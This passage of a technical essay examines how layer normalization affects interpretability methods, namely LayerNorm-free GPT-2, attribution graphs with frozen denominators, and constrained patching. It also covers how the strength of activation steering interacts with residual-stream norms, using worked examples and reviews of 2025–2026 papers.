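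Removing the layer norms does change the model's internals. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's stream is no longer exceptionally long. Its length stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token drops from 55% to 45%. The confidence neurons keep their long output vectors and still write mostly into directions that the unembedding ignores, but they no longer do anything. So a researcher who found the same heads and neurons in both models would still have to check that they do the same job.

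All of these results come from the 2019 GPT-2 family, and the attribution and patching tests cover only its smallest model. The conference version of the 2025 paper has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Its abstract replaces the earlier claim that layer norm can't play a substantial role in language modelling with the claim that layer norm isn't essential for comparable performance in these models.

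Baroni and colleagues propose using the norm-free models in place of the originals, but warn that the two aren't exactly alike. Their patching heatmaps for the indirect object task look much alike in the three versions of GPT-2 small, which is some evidence that the task depends on the same layers and positions in each. They patched whole residual streams, though, so the heatmaps can't show whether the task is still divided between the name movers and backup heads in the same way.

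## Attribution graphs: a frozen model tested against the real one

Baroni and colleagues retrained GPT-2 until it could run with constant scales. Researchers at Anthropic instead leave the model unchanged and build a second one for a single prompt, with the scales held constant. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer research model called 18L and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the chosen prompt, the second model gives exactly the same output as the original. It is less clear how well the second model predicts the effect of changing something inside the original.

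### Replacing the MLPs and freezing the rest

Individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, a very large set of artificial neurons called features, of which roughly a hundred are active at any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer through its encoder vector. If the result exceeds a threshold, the feature adds a separate decoder vector to the MLP output of that layer and of each later layer. Training pushes the sum of these decoder vectors at each layer towards the real MLP output. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital".

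The transcoder features only approximate the MLPs they replace. The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku has an error of 21.7%. When the features replace 18L's MLPs and everything else runs as usual, including normalization, the resulting model picks the same next token as 18L on only half of the test prompts, all of which 18L got right with less than 80% confidence.

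To study one prompt more exactly, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which differs from the original in three ways:

- The features replace the MLPs.
- Every attention pattern and normalization denominator keeps its value from the original model's run on the prompt.
- At each layer and token, a constant error term adds back whatever the features got wrong about the MLP output.

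Every activation and logit now matches the original model. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so a feature's value before the threshold (its preactivation) depends linearly on the activations of earlier features. The attribution graph maps these dependencies. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens, and each edge gives one node's contribution to another.

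### The scale inside one edge

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\mathsf T}\, J_\ell^{\blacktriangledown}\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}_\ell$ links the target's stream to the source's stream at layer $\ell$. It comes from a backward pass that treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants.

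The frozen scale is inside $J^{\blacktriangledown}$. Suppose the two features sit at different tokens with one attention layer between them. Writing $d_s$ for the source's decoder vector, the edge becomes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_h \frac{p_h}{S}\; e_t^{\mathsf T} M_h P\, d_s$$

where $p_h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the source token, $M_h$ is the matrix through which the head copies (with the layer norm's gain folded in), and $P$ does the centring. $S$ is the scale recorded at the source token just before the attention layer. A path through two attention layers has two such scales in its denominator, and an edge to a logit also has the final one. Ameisen and colleagues write out the attention weights and copying matrices for each path but leave the scales implicit. A path that stays at one token and passes through no head has no scale in it, because in their equations features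 read the stream before normalization.

The edges add up only if the denominator is constant. In the toy model, multiplying the ordinary slope of T's logit at (8, 6) by A, B and the remainder gives 0.144, −0.204 and 0.060. These sum to zero because scaling the whole stream doesn't change a normalized output. With the denominator held at 10, the products are the three frozen shares, which sum to the full logit of 0.80.

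### Exact on the prompt, a prediction after a change

Suppose a source feature has an activation of 4, one head's attention weight on that feature's token is 0.6, the product of encoder, copying matrix and decoder is 5, and the normalization scale is 10. The edge weight is 4 × 0.6 × 5 / 10 = 1.2. Another feature at the same token contributes 0.7 through the same head, and the error term contributes 0.2. The target's preactivation is therefore 2.1. This exceeds its threshold of 1.0, so the target is active.

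If a researcher sets the source feature to zero, the graph predicts a preactivation of 0.9, which switches the target off. In the real model, removing the feature's output may also reduce the norm of the residual stream at the source token. If the normalization scale falls from 10 to 8.5, the remaining 0.9 becomes 1.06 and the target stays on. The attention pattern could also change, and the real MLP's output could change in ways the features don't capture.

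Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. The comparison overstates how accurately the model handles normalization, because a first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope at its starting point and a model with frozen denominators doesn't. The frozen model's predictions can therefore be wrong even for tiny changes, such as removing a tenth of A from the toy model.

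Frozen denominators also leave some influences out of the graph. In 18L, as in several older model families, the residual stream's norm grows exponentially with depth. One conjecture is that later layers drown out old information by writing larger vectors, which raises the denominators. The graph reflects this through the larger denominators it records, but it has no edge from the features that wrote the large vectors to the features they drowned out. An entropy neuron's effect would be missing for the same reason. In discussing limitations, Ameisen and colleagues cover problems such as missing attention circuits and reconstruction errors at length, but mention normalization only as a suspected cause of one poor test result.

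### Constrained patching

Because the graph describes the replacement, Ameisen and colleagues test its claims by changing features in the original model. Their main method is constrained patching:

1. Run the prompt unmodified and record the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature and a new value for it, typically its original activation with the sign reversed.
3. Choose a range of layers. For each one, calculate what the MLP output would be with the feature at its new value and everything else as recorded.
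4. Run the model with the MLP outputs in that range clamped to these values. MLPs after the range respond normally to the stream they receive.

Clamping avoids counting an effect twice. A layer 1 feature may write to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model part of layer 3's output may be a response to layer 2's. Adding the feature's vectors at both layers during an ordinary run would count that part twice. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range so they can respond to the change. This captures more of the knock-on effects, but the repeated encoding and decoding can cause cascading errors.

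Attention patterns keep their clean values in these experiments. The description of constrained patching doesn't mention the normalization denominators, but they were probably recomputed, at least in the later comparison of the replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues suggest there that missing denominators in the replacement model may explain a mismatch between the two, and denominators frozen in both models could not cause one.

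One test used the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". Reversing the features for each word suppressed the features for that word's initial, as the graph predicted. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final digit 9 changed the answer to 91, though by the same reasoning it would have been 92.

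These case studies are a weak check on effect sizes. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features at once, looked at the direction of the effect, and used the layer range that gave the largest effect. They point out that a direct edge is nearly certain to pass a patching test, because patching applies the same decoder vector, encoder vector and attention pattern that define the edge. Patching is more informative about whether the effect continues as predicted from the second feature to a third and on to the output.

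Setting a feature to zero often changes too little, so the researchers multiply its original value by a negative number instead, going as far as −5 in one case. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Recomputing the normalization scales would weaken the effects further, as it does in self-repair.

### Agreement by distance downstream

For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, with the patch covering three layers, and recorded how the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with each feature's influence in the graph, which sums over all paths between two features. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72.

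The rank correlation is a weak test of the scale of the predicted effects, because it would stay the same if every prediction were twice as large as it should be. The comparison also used absolute values, so an effect predicted with the wrong sign would still count as agreement.

Another experiment is more informative because it compares, layer by layer, how the same change affects activations in the local replacement model and in 18L. The changes were adding a feature's encoder vector to the stream, adding a random vector, and altering an earlier feature. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual effects was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Further downstream, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size became badly wrong.

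The two figures for the first layer fit together. If the error is measured relative to the squared length of the actual change, two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. So one layer downstream the predicted change could have the right length and be off only in direction. (A prediction 60% as long as the real change would give the same error, and averages over many changes don't have to follow the formula.)

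### How much of the error is normalization

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing denominators explain why the sizes are wrong even when the directions are still correlated. For example, suppose the clean stream has length 10 at every layer and we add a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. With frozen scales, each later layer adds another 20% of the change in the same direction. With recomputed scales, the change is divided by the longer stream's length before each layer reads it, so each layer adds less.

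| Layers after the change | Length of the change, frozen | Length of the change, recomputed | Frozen relative to recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.89 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 12.44 | 10.66 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 30.96 | 18.67 | 1.66 |

The direction is right at every layer, but the length is 2% too large after one layer and 66% too large after ten. This resembles the reported pattern, though the example assumes that every layer amplifies the change, and real layers may also dampen it.

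The denominators can't be the whole explanation, because the errors in magnitude were worse for larger transcoders, while the frozen scales are the same for every transcoder size. The errors also built up slightly faster over several layers for the largest per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer's MLP output. The features' imperfect imitation of the MLPs must therefore contribute, either separately or by introducing larger errors into a model that has nothing to limit them.

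Attention patterns can't explain this mismatch, because Ameisen and colleagues froze them in both models. Since they compared the frozen model with a version of 18L whose attention can't respond, agreement with the freely running model could be lower. They found that freezing attention on multiple-choice questions keeps the answer from changing, so the frozen model misses the most important effect in those cases.

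Running 18L with its denominators frozen as well would isolate the contribution of normalization, because any difference from the ordinary run of 18L would come from the scales. The mismatch that remained would come from the features. Ameisen and colleagues don't report this control.

### Interventions in circuit-tracer

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes these graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its attribution step freezes attention patterns and layer norm scales, which makes the edges exact, and takes one backward pass per target node.

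To test a graph, the user specifies a feature's layer, token position and index, together with a new value. The library offers three kinds of patching:

- Iterative patching is the default and lets later features respond.
- Constrained patching clamps the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers.
- Direct-effects patching is also available, though the paper doesn't define it.

The paper also doesn't specify which of these freeze normalization. Direct-effects patching should freeze it if it is meant to reproduce the edges, because the edges are direct effects at frozen scales. The definition doesn't determine whether the other two should. The Python Package Index (PyPI) page for *circuit-tracer* lists features for models of up to 27 billion parameters but describes interventions only in general terms. Users can check whether the library freezes normalization, because its default model class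 is built on TransformerLens and gives access to the same internal values. If a layer's scale is the same with and without the intervention even though the stream's length has changed, the library has frozen it.

In one demonstration, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues asked Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They then multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value, clamping layers 16 to 21. "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. This is good evidence that the features represent the state. But such large multiples can change the length of the residual stream a lot, so the new probabilities probably depend on whether the scales of the later layer norms were frozen or recomputed.

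### Normalization in attention scores

The original graphs show what a head copied but not why it attended to that token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this by splitting each attention score into products of one feature at the attending token and one at the source token. Where a layer norm comes before the query and key matrices, they first pass each feature's vector through a linearized version of it. They don't say how they linearize it, but dividing by the recorded scale would make the products, together with bias and error terms, add up to the score.

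Each product then has the frozen scales of both tokens in its denominator. In the real model, an edit that changes the source token's scale would change all of that token's products by the same factor. The list of products omits this effect because no particular pair of features produces it.

To trace which heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues also switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features. The switch makes the edges through MLPs nonlinear again, so freezing the denominators and attention patterns no longer makes every edge exact.

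One experiment by Kamath and colleagues shows how much freezing attention can change an intervention's effect. After an earlier mention of Aunt Sally, Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". When they suppressed a feature for the names of aunts and uncles, but only in the attention scores of selected heads, the model switched to generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suggest that later heads otherwise compensate, as in the Hydra effect, but they didn't test how much of the compensation comes from rescaling.

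### A frozen denominator in an image generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply the method to FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer that turns random noise into an image over several steps. Text and image tokens have separate residual streams in its first 19 blocks and interact through attention. The model computes the gain and shift after each layer norm from the current step and the prompt, whereas in GPT-2 they are learned constants. They stay fixed within one graph, which covers a single step.

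Mazur and colleagues recompute the mean in every layer norm, because that is a linear operation, but freeze the denominator at its value on the original input. Their transcoders read the same normalized input as the MLPs, so the denominator of the target feature's own layer norm is frozen too, along with those in the attention layers. Before pruning, the contributions of earlier features, error terms and input tokens add up exactly to the target's preactivation minus a constant. After pruning, named features account for 46% of that quantity for image features and 84% for text features. Error terms account for another 30% for image features, so predictions about them could be quite inaccurate even if freezing normalization introduced no error.

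Mazur and colleagues test the graphs by multiplying a feature's activation by a constant. The feature's own MLP runs through its transcoder and the rest of the model runs unchanged, so later layer norms recompute their scales and attention patterns can change. The multipliers are often extreme, such as −80, and at that size a prediction based on the original scales would be a poor numerical estimate.

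The tests therefore measure how well the graph identifies features worth changing. FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. On eight prompts of this kind, the unmodified model used the requested colour in 36.2% of images. Suppressing the feature for red raised this to 56.2%. Suppressing three more features chosen from the graph raised it to 82.1%, while suppressing three chosen because they tend to be active alongside the red feature raised it to 76.7%. That difference was not statistically significant, but suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%.

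## Steering by addition: how large the vector should be

Steering a model with the vector $\alpha v$ hardly changes the text when the strength α is small, and makes the model repeat itself or stop making sense when α is large. This is partly because adding the vector lengthens the residual stream, and the later layer norms divide by the new length. Raising α therefore strengthens the steering direction while weakening everything else in the stream, including what earlier layers extracted from the prompt.

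### A vector at right angles to the stream

Let the stream at one token have length $r$ and the added vector length $cr$, so that $c$ is the relative strength. If the two are at right angles, the new length is $r\sqrt{1+c^2}$ by Pythagoras, and the norm ratio is $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. A recomputed layer norm divides by this longer length. If the clean normalized stream counts as having length 1, the weights after the division are

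$$\text{original content: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{steering direction: } \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

When layer normalization is recomputed, the squares of the weights on the original content and the steering direction always add up to 1, so increasing the steering direction's weight reduces the weight on the original content. With frozen normalization, the original content keeps the same weight however large the steering vector is.

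| Relative strength $c$ | Norm ratio | Original, recomputed | Steering, recomputed | Original, frozen | Steering, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.123 | 0.243 | 0.970 | 1 | 4 |

When the normalization scale is recomputed, a steering vector with $c = 4$ reduces the original activation to less than a quarter of its usual weight in the next layer's input, so it suppresses the prompt as well as adding a concept. When the scale is frozen, the original activation keeps its full weight, and the steering vector's weight grows without limit as $c$ increases.

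The steering direction is $c$ times as strong as the original content whether normalization is frozen or recomputed. The choice changes the absolute size of both, which matters wherever a layer has a threshold or a softmax. Consider the MLP neuron from the opening section, whose weights contribute 2.0 and whose bias is −1.5. If normalization is recomputed, a steering vector at right angles to both the stream and those weights reduces the 2.0 to 1.41 at $c = 1$. The neuron's input then falls below zero, and its output is nearly zero.

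At small strengths, the original content shrinks by a fraction of only about $c^2/2$, or 0.5% at $c = 0.1$ and 2% at $c = 0.2$. The steering weight at these strengths is already close to $c$.

Real steering vectors aren't exactly at right angles to the stream. If the cosine of the angle between them is $q$, the norm ratio is $\sqrt{1 + 2cq + c^2}$. At $c = 1$, a vector with $q = 0.5$ makes the stream 1.73 times as long, so recomputing the layer norm shrinks the original content to 0.58 of its usual size. A vector with $q = -0.5$ leaves the length unchanged, so recomputing and freezing give the same result at the next layer norm. Random directions in a stream with thousands of coordinates are nearly at right angles to it, but directions extracted from the model's own activations needn't be.

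The weights also change with depth. If the later layers make the stream four times as long by writing vectors at right angles to everything already there, a vector with $c = 1$ at the steered layer has a relative strength of about 0.25 at the final layer norm, where the rescaling shrinks the rest of the stream by only 3%. The rest of the stream is suppressed most in the layers just after the steered one, and those layers' weakened responses to the prompt then affect all later layers.

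### How token probabilities respond

For example, a researcher might steer the prompt "The weather today is" towards sadness at the last layer, so that only the final layer norm follows. The prompt contributes 8 to the logit of "sunny", 4 to "gloomy" and 0 to "despair". The steering vector is at right angles to the residual stream and contributes 0, 5 and 8 to the same three logits for each unit of relative strength.

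| $c$ | "sunny", recomputed | "gloomy", recomputed | "despair", recomputed | "sunny", frozen | "gloomy", frozen | "despair", frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 13% | 87% | 0% | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| No limit | 0.03% | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

"Gloomy" fits both the prompt and the concept. With either the frozen or the recomputed scale, its probability rises at first, then falls as "despair", which the vector favours more, overtakes it. At large strengths, the recomputed logits settle at 0, 5 and 8, the steering vector's own contributions, and the probabilities stop changing, while the frozen logits keep moving apart until one token has nearly all the probability.

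### The limit of a very large vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that the same thing happens in a full transformer when a researcher steers at any layer. As α grows, the logits tend to

$$\mathrm{LN}(v)\,W_U^{\mathsf T}$$

which is what the model would output if its final residual stream contained the steering vector and nothing else. (Here the stream is a row vector, so the unembedding matrix stands on the right.) The argument has four steps:

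1. After the intervention, the stream at the steered layer is $h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the clean stream. Each later attention head and MLP reads the stream through a layer norm.
2. A layer norm's output has a fixed length, apart from the learned gain and bias, however long its input is. The heads and MLPs therefore receive bounded inputs and write bounded outputs.
3. The final stream is $h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$, where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later layers write. There are finitely many of them, so $R(\alpha)$ stays below a fixed bound whatever α is.
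4. For large α, the term $\alpha v$ dwarfs the other two. The final layer norm ignores length, so its output tends to $\mathrm{LN}(v)$.

With a large negative α, the logits tend to those of $-v$ instead. The proof assumes that the steering vector is nonzero at the position in question. If the layer norm includes centring, at least two of the vector's coordinates must also differ.

The limit doesn't contain $h$, so the output distribution no longer depends on the prompt. The second step of the argument fails if the scales are frozen, because the inputs to the later heads and MLPs would then grow with α. Their outputs could grow too, and the logits need not approach a finite value.

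### A vector inserted after the layer norm

When researchers trained a steering vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, the input layer norm of one layer limited what the vector could do. Performance recovered when they inserted the vector after that norm.

This may be because layer norm rescales a vector added before it together with the original content. However long the vector is, its weight cannot exceed 1, and a weight close to 1 leaves almost none of the original content. If the researcher adds the vector after the norm, the attention heads read the sum without any division, so the original content keeps its full weight and training can make the vector as strong as needed. For that one layer, this is equivalent to freezing the scale.

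The move also makes the result harder to attribute. A vector inserted after the input norm is never added to the residual stream, so later layers receive only what the heads write in response to it. This could explain part of the recovery.

### A theory without layer norm

The limit is the only one of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' main theoretical results that includes layer norm. They derive the others from a model with no attention, MLPs or normalization, in which each context has one freely trained vector and a single matrix turns this vector into logits. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

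The steering vector in this theory is a difference of means, the average vector over contexts that express the concept minus the average over contexts that don't. Steering then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $M(z)$ is the average log probability of token $z$ in the contexts with the concept minus its average in the others. Three results follow:

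- Most tokens rise in probability, peak and then fall. A token keeps rising until the average of $M$ over the steered output overtakes its own $M$. Tokens of the target concept peak at a higher α than other tokens, and only tokens with the very highest $M$ rise throughout.
- The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve as α increases.
- The loss has its minimum at α = 0 and grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$ nearby. The coefficient is half the variance of $M$ under the model's own predictions, averaged over contexts.

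The logits in this model change linearly with α, as in the frozen columns of the weather table. As α grows, all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest $M$. The log probability of any other token falls by a fixed amount for each unit of α, so the loss grows without limit. In the weather example, if "sunny" is the correct word, the frozen loss is 24 at $c = 4$ and rises by 8 for each further unit, while the recomputed loss is 6 at $c = 4$ and never exceeds about 8.05. Recomputed normalization therefore explains a loss that levels off at high strengths, which the simple theory can't produce.

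### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral with up to 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, they averaged a model's activations over 500 texts that expressed it and subtracted the average over 500 that didn't. They usually added the resulting vector at a middle layer, at every position of the prompt.

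They plotted the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as in the simple theory. These tokens were often obviously related to the concept, such as "sadness" and "despair" for depression or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. But the plots include only tokens that were still near the top at a very large α, so they don't show how common the pattern is among the rest of the vocabulary. When the researchers steered at the final layer, but not at earlier layers, the tokens that came to dominate were generally those with the highest or lowest $M$. That fits the theory, which has no layers between the steering vector and the logits.

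To measure how often a concept appeared in generated text, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge them. The curves of concept frequency against strength were mostly sigmoidal, but some dipped where punctuation had become the most likely next token. With Gemma 3 1B and the concept "evil", the curve spiked early because the judge wrongly counted words such as "cold" and "sad". A more precise instruction to the judge largely removed the spike. Steering at early layers gave more erratic curves.

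The peak of such a curve is a poor indicator of whether the steered model is usable, because the judge was told to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. A model near the large-strength limit would score well even though it ignores the prompt and keeps sampling the tokens that the steering vector promotes most.

The loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, had a U shape around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large positive and negative strengths. The simple theory explains the U, and the large-strength limit with layer norm explains the levelling-off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance. The theorem establishes this only for a model that has learned its data perfectly, because α = 0 is exactly at the bottom of the curve only in that case. A small push could lower the loss on a particular kind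 of text, for example a push towards mathematics on a page of algebra.

### Why the same α means different things

The effect of the coefficient α depends on the length of the steering vector, which varies with how the researcher built it, and on the length of the residual stream at that layer. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared the two lengths in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their steering vectors were between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the stream, with no clear relation to model size. With α = 4, the added vector would be between 0.48 and 1.08 times as long as the stream. If it were at right angles to the stream, the original content would keep 90% of its weight at the low end of that range and 68% at the high end.

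Differences between model families can be much larger. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average length of the residual stream vector at the layers they steered in three models.

| Model | Layer | Mean length of the stream | Relative strength of a vector of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | 20 | 1,577 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 20 | 772 | 0.013 |
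| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 | 35 | 0.29 |

A vector of length 10 has a noticeable effect on the Llama model and almost none on Qwen or Gemma. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore swept coefficients up to 1,000 for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama.

Length also varies between the layers of one model. In the research model 18L, the stream grows exponentially with depth, so a vector that is strong at layer 3 may be weak at layer 15. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that a fixed α could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Normalizing the steering vector also changes the range of α to search. Taimeskhanov and colleagues examined tokens at α = 200 with the raw difference of means and at α = 2,000 with the normalized vector.

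### A norm ratio of 1.57 where 1.18 seemed right

Dividing by an average length can also be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3 with a vector of length 1,000, and the mean stream length was 1,577, which gives a relative strength of 0.634. For a vector at right angles to the stream, the norm ratio should then be $\sqrt{1 + 0.634^2} = 1.18$, but the measured ratio was 1.57.

They attribute the gap to the generated tokens, whose streams have a mean length of only about 840. That length would give a ratio of 1.55, close to the measured value. But they also report that they average the ratio for this kind of run over the prompt positions, which excludes the generated tokens.

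Differences in stream length among the prompt's own tokens could explain the gap by themselves. The measured value is the average of the tokens' ratios, while 1.18 is the ratio for a stream of average length. Unless all the streams have the same length, the average ratio is higher, because a stream that is shorter than average raises the ratio by more than an equally longer one lowers it.

A few very long streams are enough to produce the gap. GPT-2 medium's first token, for example, has a stream nearly ten times as long as the others. Imagine a prompt of 25 tokens in which 24 streams have length 800 and one has length 20,225:

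- The mean length is 1,577.
- The vector of length 1,000 gives the 24 ordinary tokens a norm ratio of 1.60 and the long one a ratio of almost exactly 1. The average is 1.58.
- The average cosine between the streams before and after steering is 0.64.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also measured a cosine of 0.64. The lengths in this example are invented, so they aren't evidence about Qwen3, but they show that one outlier could account for both numbers. The ordinary tokens in the example have a relative strength of 1.25, about twice the 0.634 calculated from the mean. Recording the norm ratio separately for each token, or using the median length, would avoid the problem.

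### Units for relative strength

Papers from 2026 use several units for steering strength.

| Source | Length of the added vector | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues, main tests | α times the raw vector's length | Only the coefficient |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | A coefficient times a vector of length 1 | The added length, at every token |
| Wu and colleagues | A fraction of the layer's residual norm | The strength relative to the layer |
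| Xenos and colleagues | A fraction of each token's own norm | The relative strength at every token |

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) combines two of these approaches. Raj rescales all the steering vectors at a layer to the same length, so that a given α adds an equally long vector for every behaviour. The paper then varies α and also reports the added vector's length as a fraction of the layer's average stream length.

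Scaling the vector to the layer's average norm and scaling it to each token's own norm can give very different results when the norms are uneven. In the 25-token prompt, a vector scaled to half the layer average has length 789. Its relative strength is 0.99 on the ordinary tokens and 0.04 on the long one. Scaling to half of each token's own norm makes the relative strength 0.5 everywhere, but adds a vector of length 10,113 to the long stream. If that stream belongs to the first token, which many heads attend to by default, steering it this hard could disturb those heads in ways that steering ordinary tokens doesn't.

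A researcher can also scale the steering vector to the length of the mean activation. This is usually shorter than the average length of the layer's activations, because the parts that differ between tokens partly cancel when the vectors are averaged. For example, two activations of length 10 at right angles have an average length of 10, but their mean has length 7.07. A steering vector scaled to the mean's length would then have a relative strength of only 0.71.

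### What normalizing the strength changes

Wu and colleagues studied whether larger models are easier to steer. They first used raw steering vectors with a fixed layer and coefficient, and measured success by the probability of one target token. By this measure, steerability rose steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one, so it appeared to be an ability that emerges with scale.

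They then set the added vector's length to a fraction of the stream's, and chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts before testing on another. They also changed the measure to the log probability of the target (such as Paris) minus that of a control (such as Tokyo). Steering still worked at every model size, but the trend with size was no longer significant. The estimated increase was 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate increase is still possible.

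Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of the units, the measure, or the choice of layer and strength is enough to remove the trend. Their evidence is weaker than this claim, because their breakdown compares raw with normalized units and a fixed with a selected layer and strength, but uses the improved measure throughout. No combination showed a significant trend, not even raw units with a fixed layer and strength. So changing the measure was enough, but the breakdown doesn't show what normalizing the units would have done under the original measure. The intervals were also wide, in one case from −2.87 to 4.05.

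The same relative strength doesn't work equally well in every model. With the layer fixed at two thirds of the model's depth and a relative strength of 1, the share of concepts that passed all the checks varied between 25% and 88% from one Qwen3 size to the next. When the layer and strength were selected on separate concepts, the share stayed between 71% and 100%. A relative strength of 1 is a strong intervention. If the vector is at right angles to the residual stream, it cuts the original content to 71% of its size after layer normalization.

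They also found that the effect of steering rose with strength, peaked at low to intermediate values and then declined. Rescaling alone would probably not produce that decline. If the prompt gives the target a lead of $g$ over the control and the vector adds $b$ for each unit of relative strength, the lead after the final layer norm is

$$\frac{g + cb}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

On a neutral prompt, $g$ is near zero, and this expression rises towards $b$ and levels off as the vector grows. It peaks and then falls only if the prompt already favours the target. The decline more likely comes from the later heads and MLPs, which receive a residual stream unlike those in training. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute it to damage to the output distribution.

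### Strength and side effects

Raj looked at how much accuracy models lose when steered, using four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each, Raj chose a layer by its effect on the behaviour, then the α that had the largest effect while lowering accuracy on three benchmarks by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Finally, Raj tested the same settings on new questions.

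At the 1-point limit, no steering was the best choice in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed the final test. At the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed. On Wikipedia articles, which played no part in the selection, the rise in loss had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength.

The useful effect, by contrast, depended on the vector's direction. At the selected settings, the steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer on new questions by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.001. The best layers differed between models, from 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models and from 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Raj concludes that relative strength makes settings easier to compare, but that the layer and coefficient must still be searched for in each model.

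Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar split between length and direction in Qwen3. They added vectors of nearly equal length, which made the residual stream 1.50 to 1.58 times as long and gave it a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the clean stream. One vector came from a single sparse autoencoder feature, another combined three such features, and 50 were random directions. The variety of words in the output fell to 65% of normal with both the single feature and the random directions, and to 56% with the three features.

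Random directions did as much damage as a meaningful feature. We would expect this if part of the damage comes from suppressing the prompt, because suppression depends only on the vector's length and angle. The result doesn't prove this, because a random vector also adds its own content to the stream. Running the same interventions with frozen scales would help separate the two effects, since freezing removes the suppression but keeps the added content. Steering methods that keep the stream's length fixed also avoid the change of scale.

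The kind of damage did depend on direction. With the three features, 7 of 72 texts contained placeholder codes instead of content, for example in a soup recipe. With random directions, only 6 of 2,400 did, so vectors of equal relative strength can do different amounts of harm. Xenos and colleagues also used unit-length vectors for all their additive methods and chose strengths from the same set of relative values. Removing unrelated variation, such as topic and writing style, from the usual difference of means still raised scores by 75% to 151% on a benchmark of open-ended concepts.

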